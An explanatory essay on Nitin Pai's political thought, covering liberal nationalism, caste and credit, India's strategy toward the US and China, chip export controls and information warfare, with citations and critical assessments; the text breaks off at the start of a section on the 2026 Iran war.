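# Nitin Pai on technology, national power and India's interests

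## Who is Nitin Pai, and what does he think the national interest is?

Nitin Pai is an Indian writer on public policy and international affairs. He co-founded and directs the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and school of public policy in Bangalore, and writes a fortnightly column, "The Intersection", for the newspaper Mint. He studied electrical engineering and later public administration in Singapore. According to his official biography, the Takshashila Institution's *Nitin Pai*, he spent more than a decade in the Singapore government making policy for the technology sector. He moved back to India in 2012, according to Business Standard's *Nitin Pai*.

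By then he had been publishing for nine years. On his website, Pai traces the work to The Acorn, a blog he began in 2003, and to Pragati, a monthly policy magazine he started in April 2007 and regards as the precursor of Takshashila, which followed in 2010. Takshashila's founders decided to fund it only with Indian money because, as Pai explained in *Where there is no party line* (2015), foreign donations would have let opponents dismiss its arguments as a foreign agenda.

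His columns divide roughly by subject. He took a strongly realist line on foreign policy for Yahoo! India (2010–11), and wrote about East Asia for Business Standard (2010–17) and liberal nationalism for The Hindu (2015–16). His weekly column for ThePrint covered current policy. His Mint column usually connects technology with geopolitics and economics.

In the 2015 post, Pai listed the leanings that Takshashila openly advertises: freedom, a culture of tolerance, an open society and the strengthening of India's national power. He wrote that the set could be called "liberal nationalism", though the values mattered more than the label. The first three concern how Indians treat one another, while national power, a state's capacity to get its way and resist pressure, concerns how India fares among other states. Many liberals distrust the pursuit of power and many nationalists distrust tolerance,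 so the combination needs an argument, and Pai's begins with the individual citizen.

### From the citizen to the state

In *The Liberal Nationalism of Nitin Pai*, a long 2023 interview with the writer Amit Varma on the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, Pai argues that individuals matter because they can reason, and that this ability gives them rights. He derives both the vote and the market from those rights, because a person who can weigh pros and cons is entitled to choose a government and is competent to trade. His example is a pen that its owner values at 100 rupees and a buyer values at 110. A sale leaves both content, and Pai adds that society also gains from the good relations that the trade creates.

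Pai also thinks people should receive what the state owes them as a right. He dislikes the Indian custom of *ex gratia* payments, in which a government announces several hundred thousand rupees for each victim's family after a train crash. He compares it to a Mughal emperor giving the pearls from his neck to a subject who has pleased him. He argues that a republic of equals would charge a few rupees for compulsory insurance on every railway journey, and the family would then collect what it was due.

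Yogakshema is an old word in Indian political thought for the welfare that a ruler owes the people. *Yoga Kshema*, an essay from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, explains it through the Bhagavad Gita, where Krishna promises to give his devotees what they lack and preserve what they have, and through Kautilya, the ancient theorist of statecraft, whose ideal king works constantly for the yogakshema of his subjects. The Takshashila Institution's *A National Security Doctrine for India* (2019) adopts the word as its guiding idea and quotes Kautilya on means and ends: strength is power, and well-being is the goal. The doctrine is a discussion paper that the institution's Geostrategy Programme wrote and Pai did not sign, so it should not be read as his own definition of the national interest. In his own name, he has argued from reason, rights and trade. Both lines of argument put the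 citizen's welfare first, and the doctrine also ranks it above territorial integrity and ethnic identity.

The doctrine also takes its case for realism from Kautilya. Realism is the view that states have no authority above them and must protect their interests with their own power or that of allies. Kautilya compares life without such an authority to matsya-nyaya, the law of the fishes, under which the big eat the small. The state ends that condition inside a country by enforcing rights, but nobody enforces them between countries, so a government that cares about its citizens has to gather power on their behalf.

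Pai made an early realist argument in *Why India Must Swing*, a Yahoo! India column of May 2010. Paraphrasing Henry Kissinger, he argued that India should keep closer relations with Washington and Beijing than they keep with each other, and should show that it can hurt or help either one. He was scathing about helping other countries for nothing in return. When an Indian minister remarked that India had saved China from isolation at the Copenhagen climate talks, Pai objected that India should have waited until China was properly isolated before helping.

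At home there is an authority above everyone, and the danger is that a majority can capture it. Pai distinguishes democracy, which he thinks is popular, from liberal democracy, which he thinks is less so because it restricts what a majority may do to an individual. On his website he defends constitutional rights, power spread among institutions, and a supreme court whose main job is to protect the constitutional order. In 2011, when the activist Anna Hazare went on hunger strike for an anti-corruption law and much of the country cheered, Pai called the method deeply undemocratic, like a man holding a gun to his own head until parliament votes his way. He recalls receiving about 2,000 hostile messages over one weekend. One correspondent kept asking, sincerely as it turned out, what constitutional methods Pai was recommending, and Takshashila launched its public policy course in January 2012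 in response.

Pai gives economic growth such weight because it serves both the citizen and the state. For citizens, it is the way out of poverty. Varma credits him with the rule of thumb that each 1% rise in GDP lifts between 2% and 3% of the population out of poverty. This can only be right if it means 2% to 3% of the poor, since at 6% annual growth, lifting that share of the whole population would have ended Indian poverty well within a decade of the 1991 reforms. For the state, growth pays for power and helps it withstand pressure. In the 2010 column, Pai listed a weak economy, strained public finances and debts to China among the things keeping Washington from a firm China policy. In April 2025, with a trade war threatening, he judged India's domestic economy large enough to weather it. He has little patience with anything that competes with growth, and in April 2024 he warned that India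 could not afford the prescriptions of Thomas Piketty, the French economist of inequality. By December 2024, though, he was writing that growth needs ingredients from outside "the economists' cupboard", starting with social capital, the trust that allows people to cooperate.

### Hyperdiversity

Pai thinks India is short of this trust because of its hyperdiversity, which he defines in *Hyperdiversity hardens Papua New Guinea’s challenges* (2024) as the level of diversity at which net cooperation becomes negative. Diversity benefits a society but also makes agreement harder, and past some point the harm outweighs the benefits. The abstract of his Santa Fe Institute seminar, *How Do We Govern Hyperdiverse Societies?* (2023), gives the example of choosing a restaurant for lunch, which gets harder as the diners become more varied, even if they expect to eat together again. Policing, courts and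 clean streets pose the same problem on a larger scale, because everyone benefits from them but few will contribute without some confidence that strangers will too.

Pai's extreme example is Papua New Guinea, where some 10 million people speak more than 850 languages. The basic social unit there is the *wantok* ("one talk"), a small community with a common language. Members have a high level of trust in each other, and they help each other with jobs and favours. But this loyalty weakens the state, because voters expect a member of parliament to bring benefits home to the group, and national government gets little attention as a result. The police force is too small to separate warring tribes, and it went on strike over pay the month before Pai wrote.

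He sees milder versions of these troubles in India's identity-based parties, politicians who change sides, and quarrels over language. In the 2023 interview he calls India an "us-less nation". He draws on the geneticist David Reich, who describes India as a large number of small populations, and on evidence that Indians have married within their own *jatis* (the thousands of local kinship groups that make up the caste system) for at least 1,600 years. Pai says this has produced a strong sense of "us" within each community and a weak one across them. He sees signs of this in the ugly public buildings and tangled street wires that nobody regards as theirs, and in the fencing of open grounds where children of every background played together when he was a child.

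Pai draws his remedy from B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's Constitution and insisted that liberty and equality would fail without fraternity. He wants parks, libraries, government schools and public transport where people from different backgrounds mix. He has also written in praise of dinner parties, because refusing to eat together is one of the old barriers between castes. He accepts that reservations, the quotas in education and public jobs for disadvantaged castes, advance social justice, but thinks they also raise the reward for belonging to a caste. His dismissal of Piketty is somewhat at odds with his regret that rich, middle-class and poor children no longer play together in playgrounds, since that is a division of wealth as much as of caste.

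If hyperdiversity means the point where cooperation fails, it cannot also explain why cooperation fails, and Pai offers no independent measure of diversity that would identify that point in advance. India also fits the definition poorly, since Pai calls it hyperdiverse, yet it holds together well enough to collect taxes, hold elections and govern. His explanation of why India does better than Papua New Guinea is more promising. He argues that Indians' religious, ethnic and national identities cut across caste lines, so people divided in one respect are joined in another. This implies that the arrangement of a society's divisions matters more than their number, which researchers could test.

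### Credit and caste

Pai's fullest example is about money and comes from *Social capital is the fuel that Indian entrepreneurs require* (2023). In the late nineteenth century, he writes, Indian surpluses went into gold and land, while Japan gathered small savings and channelled them into industry. Pai blames the British for failing to build financial institutions, but he argues that Indians did not build them either because capital stayed inside caste communities that saw each other as rivals. A community with more money than it could invest among its own members bought assets it could hold physically, without trusting anyone to enforce a contract.

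He finds the same pattern today. He cites an estimate that small and medium businesses in India lack about $530 billion of credit they could use, and that only 14% of 64 million enterprises can borrow from formal lenders. Most of the rest rely on informal sources, notably friends and family. The research he cites on caste is mixed. Sunil Mitra Kumar and Raghupathy Venkatachalam found that farm loan applicants of different castes were approved at almost the same rate. Ashay Kadam, Prakash Singh and Jayati Chatterjee found that lower-caste entrepreneurs were more likely to get formal business loans but received significantly smaller amounts. Pai thinks a farmer can manage without a business network but a trader cannot, so loan officers take the missing network into account. He does not rule out prejudice, which is hard to distinguish from the network explanation using loan sizes alone.

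He concludes from this that government schemes can help only up to a point, and that Indians have to widen their sense of "us". He fears caste politics will do the opposite, strengthening ties within communities and weakening those between them. He has some hope for the Open Credit Enablement Network, a digital lending system that could match lenders and borrowers regardless of caste if people trust it.

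Other research is more favourable to the schemes than he is. *Does Social Identity Constrain Rural Entrepreneurship?*, a paper from the Institute of Economic Growth in Delhi, compares Indian villages by their distance from a bank branch. Where a branch was near, more people from underprivileged castes started businesses outside farming, many of them in trades that privileged castes had dominated, and formal loans accounted for the effect. In Sampreet Goraya's model of the economy, summarised in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Birth versus worth*, Indian output per head would rise by 5.6% if low- and middle-caste entrepreneurs could borrow as freely as high-caste ones. That supports Pai's claim that caste wastes capital, though the gain would come only once and equal about one good year of growth. Goraya also finds the distortion concentrated in regions where finance is underdeveloped.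 Bank branches therefore seem able to help a good deal even before people's sense of "us" changes.

### Pluralism as principle and as instrument

Arguments like these make pluralism look like a means to national strength. Pai favours a pluralist Indian identity because it can create the broadest stock of social capital, and lending across caste lines because it puts money to better use. In *One thing India can teach the West is this*, an early 2020 column in ThePrint, he warned that a nationalism insisting on one language and one religion could tear the country apart. Someone who cared only about Indian strength could accept all of this, but would abandon pluralism if uniformity made India stronger, which it might. Pai himself contrasts India's many small populations with the Han Chinese, whom he describes as one large one. If sameness makes cooperation easier, a ruthless nation-builder could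 decide to impose it.

Part of Pai's answer does not depend on strength. In the ThePrint column, he argues that Indian nationalism set out to win self-rule for people of every caste and creed, that the Constitution promised each of them justice, liberty, equality and fraternity, and that the republic has to try harder where it falls short. He took the argument beyond India in October 2023, in Mint's *Championing pluralism globally will make India a ‘vishwaguru’*. Pai held that India could be a *vishwaguru*, or teacher to the world, as an example to others, with its failings in full view and without first becoming a moral, political or economic superpower. He wrote in the column's summary line that the twenty-first century needs a better organising principle than national self-determination. A strategist who valued pluralism purely as a source of Indian power would have no reason to recommend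 it to India's rivals. Pai separates the worth of pluralism from the power of the country offering it, though the column can also be read as a bid for influence, since teachers have some over their pupils.

Pai puts the individual first and treats power as a means of protecting individuals, so the usual caricature of a realist, who puts power first and principle second, does not fit him well. His views on how states should act abroad are harder to reconcile. Two weeks before the pluralism column, he had defended covert action as an instrument of statecraft and dismissed the idea that liberal democracies do not carry out targeted killings. The following March he accused the West of endangering the world by disregarding global norms. The political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta has lately blamed realism in general for setting national interest above morality and international law, a charge that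 The Leaflet's *Is ‘Realism’ to blame for the escalating global conflict?* examines. Pai plainly thinks norms are worth having, but to defend covert action as well, he needs a rule for which norms a state may break, and his liberalism at home does not supply one.

The most searching objection is older and concerns what power does to the country that acquires it. Pai had told an audience at the Army War College in Mhow that India "must project power abroad to stay united at home". An essay in India Together, written soon after the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, disputes this on historical grounds, noting that under Indira and Rajiv Gandhi India projected power in Sri Lanka and elsewhere while Punjab and Kashmir slid into violence. Its deeper point is that a state that builds its unity around outside threats starts to define itself against an enemy, and the unity it demands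 will suppress the diversity that Pai prizes. Worse, the essay argues, majoritarians may win office and inherit the power that the realists have accumulated.

The critic infers that Pai wants an enemy, but concedes that Pai never says so. The point about inheritance is much harder to dismiss. Pai relies on the Constitution, with its courts and its limits on majorities, to protect against it. But he himself says that liberal democracy has less popular appeal than majority rule, and that what India lacks most is the fraternity that would make Indians defend one another's rights. He expects the change of outlook to take a couple of generations, while an election can transfer control of the army and the police far more quickly.

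## How does he think India should deal with the United States and China?

Pai wants the United States to stay well ahead of China, and he wants India to be important enough that neither can ignore it. He already held this view in May 2010, when he wrote his *Pax Indica* column on swinging between the two. China, he wrote, had been preparing for an adversarial relationship with the United States since the Gulf War of 1990–91 showed its leaders how far behind their army was. It looked for inexpensive ways to counter American strengths, building submarines to threaten the surface fleet and cultivating Pakistan and North Korea as proxies. Nuclear weapons had made war between India and China unattractive, so their contest had moved to the Indian Ocean, cyberspace, and access to resources and markets. Pai thought that, with China as a rival, India was better off if the United States remained the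 predominant power.

He did not think India should always take the American side. Washington was the main benefactor of Pakistan, which had long waged a proxy war against India, and domestic politics in both capitals tended to override strategy. He told readers not to be surprised if American troops left Afghanistan in 2011 and abandoned Kabul to the Taliban, which happened in 2021.

While the Indian government was focused on its land borders, Pai used his Business Standard column, Asian Balance, to urge it to rebuild economic, cultural and political ties with the countries beyond the Straits of Malacca, which connect the Indian Ocean to the South China Sea. He also wanted India to send warships beyond the straits, and he saw the 2020 border crisis with China in the Himalayas as another reason to do so.

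### Power and friendship

That summer Chinese and Indian troops confronted each other in Ladakh, a high Himalayan region where the two countries dispute the border, and in June they clashed. Pai responded with a three-part series that opened with *Power is the only currency that will work in dealing with China*, published in Mint. He argued that China will not accept India as an equal, so schemes of friendship fail, and that India has to deal with Beijing through power. He began with a January 2016 speech in which Xi Jinping said China was closer than ever to the centre of the world stage and had the ability and confidence to achieve its goals. Xi also warned of external aggression, internal division, an economic slowdown and challenges to the Communist Party's supremacy.

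In the second essay, *The global upheaval caused by China's premature power games*, Pai described how Hu Jintao had the whole Politburo study the history of the great powers in 2003, and how Hu's government then commissioned a 12-part television documentary about it. Pai thinks China's leaders must have learned that a country has to fight for great-power status and win it. According to The IAS Hub's *Global Upheaval Caused by Chinas Premature Power Games* (2020), a set of study notes on the essay, he argued that China had moved too early. In his account, its pressure hardened its neighbours' resistance and forced the United States to see it as an adversary, and its Belt and Road infrastructure lending provoked nationalist backlashes in Sri Lanka, Malaysia and even Pakistan. He also drew, according to the notes, on the strategist Edward Luttwak, who argued that countries without adequate military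 or diplomatic means of resisting China can restrict its exports and deny it raw materials and technology.

Events since then have partly supported his views. India and China reached a border agreement in October 2024, so talks can achieve something. But Chatham House's *How China–India relations will shape Asia* (2025) describes the agreement as a limit on a rivalry whose causes remain, and considers a lasting rapprochement as unlikely as a large war. That assessment fits Pai's view of friendship, but the agreement fits his view of power less well because diplomats produced it. He could reply that military power backed the diplomats, and we can't tell from this episode whether diplomacy or military power mattered more.

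### The Himalayas and the sea

Pai made his practical proposal in *How India can end Chinese transgressions*, which he wrote for ThePrint during the standoff. For about 15 years, he wrote, Indian strategists had offered two answers to Chinese incursions. Defence traditionalists and hawks wanted to hold the line and escalate if necessary, trusting in India's favourable positions and new mountain forces. Diplomats, economists and many politicians preferred to talk, because a developing country could not risk a conflict with a stronger neighbour. Pai rejects both because a war would set India back and talks bring calm for only a year or so before the next incursion.

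The most persuasive part of the column is his account of how incursions benefit China. Beijing does not explain them, so Indians guess at the cause. In 2020 they wondered whether it was India's policy on 5G networks, its rules on foreign investment, the investigation at the World Health Organization, the change in Kashmir's constitutional status or a new road. Each guess gives India a reason to soften its position on that issue. A few skirmishes in barren valleys can therefore make India hesitate over half a dozen policies without China making any demands.

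Pai thinks India should press China at sea, where it is already worried. He wanted India to increase naval operations east of Malacca at once, and then to build a force from all three services that could deploy quickly around the Indian Ocean and would eventually have its own command. He also wanted Prime Minister Narendra Modi to give up informal summits with Xi and instead meet the leaders of Vietnam, Indonesia, Singapore and Timor-Leste. India would offer to leave China alone at sea if China left India alone in the mountains.

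Pai thinks conditions favour the plan. India has the military means, ships are easy to move, and many governments in the region would welcome a stronger Indian role. China already faces the United States and several neighbours in those waters, so even a small Indian force could have a disproportionate effect.

The plan also depends on two conditions that he does not discuss. China has to value calm at sea more than pressure on the land border. Otherwise it could answer an Indian patrol by sending more troops to Ladakh, where India would feel the effect sooner. India also has to be willing to withdraw its ships if China accepts the bargain. Vietnam or Indonesia will then have helped India reach a settlement that does nothing for them, and governments that foresee this will hesitate to lend their ports.

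The crisis made the plan harder to carry out. Lowy Institute's *Crisis after crisis* points out that resources India spends on the land frontier cannot go towards countering China in the Indian Ocean, where Chinese expansion has larger consequences. According to *A Risky New Status Quo*, an analysis on the website of Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, India had not significantly improved its position in that ocean since the crisis began. Missile-equipped fighters, American naval helicopters and a home-built aircraft carrier were on the way, but these programmes all predated the clashes. Both analyses strengthen Pai's diagnosis, because they imply that China had tied India down with little effort. They also expose a gap in his remedy, because a government under pressure at its border sends its forces there, and Pai does not explain what India should give up on land to fund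 a larger role at sea.

### Autonomy and fear

Indian governments describe their aim as strategic autonomy, the freedom to choose policies without binding themselves to another power or giving in to its coercion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes their usual method as "multi-alignment", in which India deepens cooperation with the West while cultivating many other partners, so that it benefits from Western ties without estranging the others. Indians often invoke autonomy as a reason to keep some distance from Washington.

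Pai argues that a country is not autonomous if it avoids options for fear of provoking China. By this standard, a government that declined joint patrols with the American navy to avoid upsetting Beijing would have let Beijing decide, even if it looked independent of Washington.

The guesswork of 2020 shows that the danger is real. But restraint can also be good judgement. A weaker country may decide that a provocation would do it more harm than good, and outsiders will struggle to tell that decision from fear. A fairer test of autonomy is whether India could withstand China's reaction if it went ahead. Autonomy would then depend on capacity, which fits Pai's realism but makes the term a less useful guide to any particular decision.

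*The Partner System Repriced* (2026), a Takshashila Institution paper that is not Pai's own work, argues that autonomy also makes India a lower priority in American planning. It compares this to an insurance premium and still recommends autonomy, along with more partners, more capability at home and a permanent professional presence in Washington.

### The West loses its credit

In 2010 Pai doubted that the United States would be a reliable partner for India. By 2023 his complaint had broadened to the West's standing as the guardian of international rules. A month into the Gaza war, he wrote in Mint's *The world cannot escape repercussions of the ongoing war in West Asia* that the effects of Hamas's terrorism and Israel's massive retaliation would haunt the world for at least another generation. He argued that Hamas had shown that terrorism can advance a political cause, because it put the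 two-state solution back under discussion when Israel had been close to a rapprochement with Arab powers. His summary in *The Acorn* adds two other lasting consequences: the acceptance of collective punishment and the West's loss of credibility.

He developed the complaint in March 2024, in *The West’s disregard for global norms is endangering the world*. The column opens in 416 BCE, when an Athenian fleet demanded the submission of Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. The Athenians said that justice matters only between equals in power. They later starved the city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Pai sees the same attitude in how the United States, China and Russia are breaking down the rules-based order. He reserves his anger for the West because China and Russia never claimed to be promoting such an order. He considers the World Trade Organization dead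 and says the United States "asphyxiated it".

In the column, Pai argues against an essay by the Nobel laureate economist Angus Deaton, who had come to think that people have obligations to their fellow citizens that they do not have to foreigners. Pai replies that if rich countries may put their own workers first in trade, poor countries may put their own citizens first on climate, with more justification, since the West emitted most of the carbon. Developing countries are making expensive investments assuming the West will keep its side of the bargain. The Trump administration had already abandoned the Paris climate agreement once, in 2017, and Pai accuses the European Union of passing the burden to others.

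The charge of inconsistency is a good one, but Deaton's principle is close to Pai's own. Pai also thinks a state exists to serve its citizens, and his advice on the United States and China starts from India's interests. His predictions of how others will respond are more convincing. He concedes that Western governments always supported international law out of self-interest, as realists would expect. But until about a decade earlier, he thinks, there was a growing belief that laws and institutions could settle hard disputes. He thinks this belief has since gone, and without it no government can take a deal at face value.

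In 2025 Donald Trump's second administration imposed tariffs that Pai called atrocious, and China helped Pakistan during its brief conflict with India. That September, in *India Isn't a Global Swing Power but Should Aim to Become One* (2025), Pai concluded that India had been unable to deter either country. He did not blame the government of the day, because for two decades both main parties had sought closer ties with the United States and small-group partnerships, been wary of China, and given less attention to India's neighbours and the developing world.

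His largest change of mind about India itself concerns why it failed to swing between the United States and China. In 2010 he blamed its leaders' attachment to their dogmas, which implied that better judgement would be enough. By 2025 he thought India lacked the weight to do it. In the same column, he repeated his preference for a wide gap between the two countries. He kept this preference despite his disillusionment with the United States because he had based it on the danger from China, which is no smaller when the United States is less trustworthy.

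New Delhi has since moved in a similar direction. Chatham House's *Despite reset in India–US relations, New Delhi retains commitment to strategic hedging* (2026) lists trade deals that India concluded with Oman, New Zealand, Britain and the European Union between the start of 2025 and January 2026. It predicts that India will remain cautious despite better relations with Washington, partly because Trump courted Pakistan after the conflict.

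### Has China's rise ended?

In 2018 Pai saw "the beginning of the end of China's rise". He was partly right. In *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the strategist Ashley Tellis puts China's growth at 4–5% a year, down from an average near 9% over the reform period. China has a property crisis, indebted local governments and narrowing access to Western markets. Its population began to shrink in 2022.

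But China is still rising, even if more slowly. Its economy was roughly the size of India's in 1980 and is now almost five times as large. Growing at 4%, it still adds about three times as much output each year as India does at its usual 6.5%. China is also growing faster in real terms than the 2–3% that Tellis assumes for the United States, so on that measure the gap between the two, which Pai wants to keep wide, is narrowing.

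China's technological progress also counts against Pai's forecast. In November 2023, when Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips, Pai saw a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden as a sign of Beijing's vulnerabilities. Two years later Tellis judged that China's achievements in fields such as AI, robotics, energy storage and electric vehicles rivalled American innovation, and thought they might raise its growth rate despite its ageing population. Pai was right that China's fastest growth was over. So far he has been wrong that its rise was ending, though he set no deadline for the "beginning of the end", so he could still claim success decades from now.

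### Two great powers or many?

In 2021 Pai put his name to a more bullish view of China in *India's Path to Power*, a strategy he wrote with seven others, including Yamini Aiyar, Sunil Khilnani and the former foreign secretaries Shivshankar Menon and Shyam Saran. The group, which worked on it from May 2020 to September 2021, expected China to become the leading economic power within the decade without closing much of its military gap with the United States. According to the preface, the members would not all agree with every line, but all of them fully endorse the basic principles.

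Strategic autonomy is one of those principles. The authors defined it as independent judgement and the capacity to secure India's interests without depending excessively on other powers. They thought it would become harder to pursue and more necessary. They expected American rivalry with China to make India a valued partner, but warned that periods of détente would limit what India could gain from it. They also thought India's influence came from the example it set through growth, social inclusion, democracy and a liberal constitution. They considered all four to be in trouble, and thought India was more likely to hold itself back than to be held back by another country.

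Tellis thinks this whole approach is based on a misreading of the world. He projects the size of the major economies in 2050 at a range of growth rates. If India grows at 6% and China at only 2%, China's economy will still be nearly twice as large as India's, and if China grows at 4%, it will be about three times as large. India comes close to parity only if it grows at 8% for 25 years while China grows at 2%. At the more likely rate of 6%, India's income per head in 2050 would be about $10,500, below today's threshold for a high-income country. The United States and China would be far more powerful than the other great powers, and India would be the weakest of them all. Tellis concludes that India will need an outside ally to balance China, most obviously the United States, and that by promoting a multipolar order India works against the partner it needs.

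Part of this dispute is about definitions. Tellis compares countries' capabilities, and by that measure two countries are far ahead of the rest. Pai and his co-authors call a world bipolar when the rivalry between two powers subordinates everyone else's interests. They did not think the rivalry between the United States and China did this, although they stopped short of calling the world multipolar. Both descriptions can be true, because India cannot match China but can still sign a trade deal with Europe without anyone's permission.

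The disagreement over alliance is more substantial, and recent events have weakened Tellis's case. He acknowledges that successive American presidents supported India's rise until Trump's second term. The United States has since singled India out for tariffs and courted Pakistan, which makes an alliance with it a poor substitute for India's own strength. Pai's column of September 2025, published five weeks before Tellis's paper, also conceded India's weakness, but he drew the opposite lesson, that India should become strong enough for both powers to need its support.

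According to Tellis's history of American policy, Washington invested in India largely because it wanted a counterweight to a rising China. The further China falls behind, the less the United States needs India's help, so Pai's wish for a wide gap between the two powers conflicts with his wish for both to need India. To achieve both, India would have to offer them something besides its weight in the balance of power.

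## How does he think technology becomes national power?

Technology is one thing India could offer, and Pai thinks it now gives states power, as land, sea routes and factories once did. He believes the world has entered an Information Age, in which societies organise themselves around information and its effects. In *Interrogating Power and Legitimacy in the Information Age from an Indian Perspective* (2023), Pranay Kotasthane and Pai, colleagues at Takshashila, observe that much of international politics still relies on structures from the Industrial Age. In his own columns and papers, Pai describes three ways a state can draw power from technology: controlling the supply of chips, influencing what people think, and using commercial technology to fight.

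### Chips

In *Power flows from the pins of microchips*, Pai (2024) calls chips the main physical form of the "currency of power" in this age. Data and algorithms are abstract, but a government can stop a shipment of hardware, and almost everything depends on chips. He also calls them zero-sum goods in an economy that is mostly not zero-sum. Two countries can use the same algorithm at once, but only one can have a given chip. This overstates the case, since factories can make more chips, although the ability to make the most advanced ones is scarce.

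That scarcity gives some governments power over others. A Chinese chipmaker needs foreign machines, parts, raw materials and service contracts, and for some of these it has hardly any choice of supplier. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A government that can block such a company's sales can keep its customers from advancing. Spending more does not solve the problem quickly, because the customer has to recreate decades of know-how while the leading companies keep improving their technology. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of such positions "weaponised interdependence".

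The United States controls only some of these points, so it depends on allies who lose money by cooperating. Pai writes that since 2022 Washington has pushed Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to restrict their own sales to China, which used to buy half the world's chips.

American officials justify the controls by pointing to weapons and mass surveillance. Pai thinks this is true but narrow. The best chips help the United States dominate the world economy, so withholding them also contains China as an economic competitor. Xi Jinping calls this economic strangulation, and Pai accepts his description of the policy but doesn't share his objection to it.

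Pai (2023) predicted that the United States would continue to contain China's technology because the controls hurt China. He thought they could set China back by as much as a decade, and that Beijing could do little to retaliate beyond restricting some rare earths, a group of metals needed for electronics and magnets.

Three years later, under a different president, the prediction about American policy looks broadly right. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia processors had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Companies will need licences to ship such chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce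 Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The department announced the rule even though Donald Trump was due to visit China that week.

The US has continued its policy of containment, but less consistently than Pai's theory implies, because commerce and scandal have influenced it as well as strategy. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A government that saw chips purely as a source of national power would not have agreed to this. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales abroad. The Wall Street Journal also linked the November rule to the troubles of Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier amid a scandal involving a former executive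 of a Singapore data-centre company.

Pai underestimated China's ability to retaliate. In *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI*, Kotasthane describes how Beijing used restrictions on rare earth processing as leverage in the technology dispute. He also reports that the mining company Lynas began producing heavy rare earths in Malaysia, apparently the first commercial-scale refining of them outside China in twenty years. China still dominates the processing, but its restrictions have encouraged customers to seek other sources.

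Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) warns that American chip controls carry the same risk. Pai expects China to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its own supply chain, and the industry to split into two ecosystems within a decade. The two would diverge at the cutting edge but share many suppliers lower down. He also concedes that better algorithms and computing methods could give China another path. If they do, holding back its chips will limit its power less than his currency metaphor suggests.

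### Minds

Pai's interest in the politics of information began with the protests of 2011. In *The flash mobs of class warfare*, Pai (2011) asked why people in Egypt, India, the United States and China had taken to the streets in the same year, over grievances that were mostly old and had little in common. He thought it was because mobile phones had made societies "radically networked". A text message could now gather a crowd without local organisers, so the authorities had no middle-level leaders to detain beforehand. Crowds also formed faster than officials could respond. Governments then acted late and with too much force, and lost legitimacy with television viewers even when the law was on their side.

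Pai and Shankar (2015) generalized this into a contrast between a flat, fast-moving society and a government that works through ranks and separate departments. Pai had suggested in 2011 that the country that best reinvents itself for the Information Age might become the next great superpower.

Those essays concern citizens and their own governments. Pai (2024) turns to foreign governments in *Narrative Dominance, Information Warfare and the Freedom to Think*, a later paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. If a message can move a crowd without a leader, a foreign state that shapes the message may be able to move the crowd too. Pai defines information warfare as the use of information to influence political decisions without necessarily using physical force. It includes propaganda and hacking, as well as missile tests and terrorist attacks when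 their purpose is psychological. He divides the field into four levels, from a civilisation's beliefs down to its machines.

| Level | What an adversary tries to influence | Speed | Pai's main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General epistemic | A society's values and its understanding of reality | Usually generations | Education and media that encourage free inquiry, reason and pluralism |
| Contextual epistemic | Public opinion on a particular subject | Usually slow, but a focused campaign can work before an election | Competitive media, open technology, labels for foreign political actors |
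| Directive | The judgement of politicians, officials, generals and business leaders | Weeks or months | Diverse advisers, dispersed decisions, public consultation |
| Executive | Networks, data, infrastructure and chains of command | Extremely fast | Cybersecurity, offensive cyber operations, a skilled domestic workforce |

Pai calls the overall aim "cognitive autonomy" in the paper, but on his website he introduces the paper as a case for "cognitive security" (Pai 2024). Both terms mean protecting citizens' ability to think for themselves, free public debate, and leaders' freedom to make policy without manipulation. His advice on the directive level also addresses the problem he identified in 2011. He wants agencies to coordinate with one another instead of obeying a single chain of command, which would make government a little more like the networked society it governs.

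He sees that a state strong enough to win this contest abroad could turn the same methods on its own people. He argues that a government that makes its citizens believe falsehoods violates their rights and sets up its own downfall, citing the Soviet Union and Mao's China as examples. He therefore wants constitutional limits on information power. But he also recommends letting governments designate information sources as foreign political actors and make them identify themselves as such, which would test those limits. Russia has used a "foreign agent" label to stigmatise independent journalists, so the risk of abuse depends on who applies the label and whether a court can remove it.

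His safeguards also protect only a state's own citizens. Pai calls freedom of thought the most fundamental of rights, yet his realism leads him to conclude that states have little choice but to wage information warfare, which threatens that freedom for people in other countries. Here, as with covert action, he applies his liberalism mostly within a state's borders.

The paper contains some evidence that such campaigns are less powerful than he fears. Many Indians sympathised with Russia after it invaded Ukraine, even though they got their foreign news overwhelmingly from Western media and Russia's propaganda effort was fairly small. Pai attributes this to memories of Soviet support, dependence on Russian arms and suspicion of Western motives, which seem to have mattered more than the information Indians were receiving.

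He has also become less confident that networks favour citizens. In 2011 he thought Chinese censorship did not work very well and that radically networked societies threatened authoritarian governments as much as democratic ones. By 2024 he wrote that China's closed information order, though expensive, strengthens authoritarian regimes' hold on power. He still expects people to prefer openness when given the choice, but a successful censor can deny them that choice for a long time.

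### War

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies, including Apple and Palantir, as "legitimate targets", according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026).

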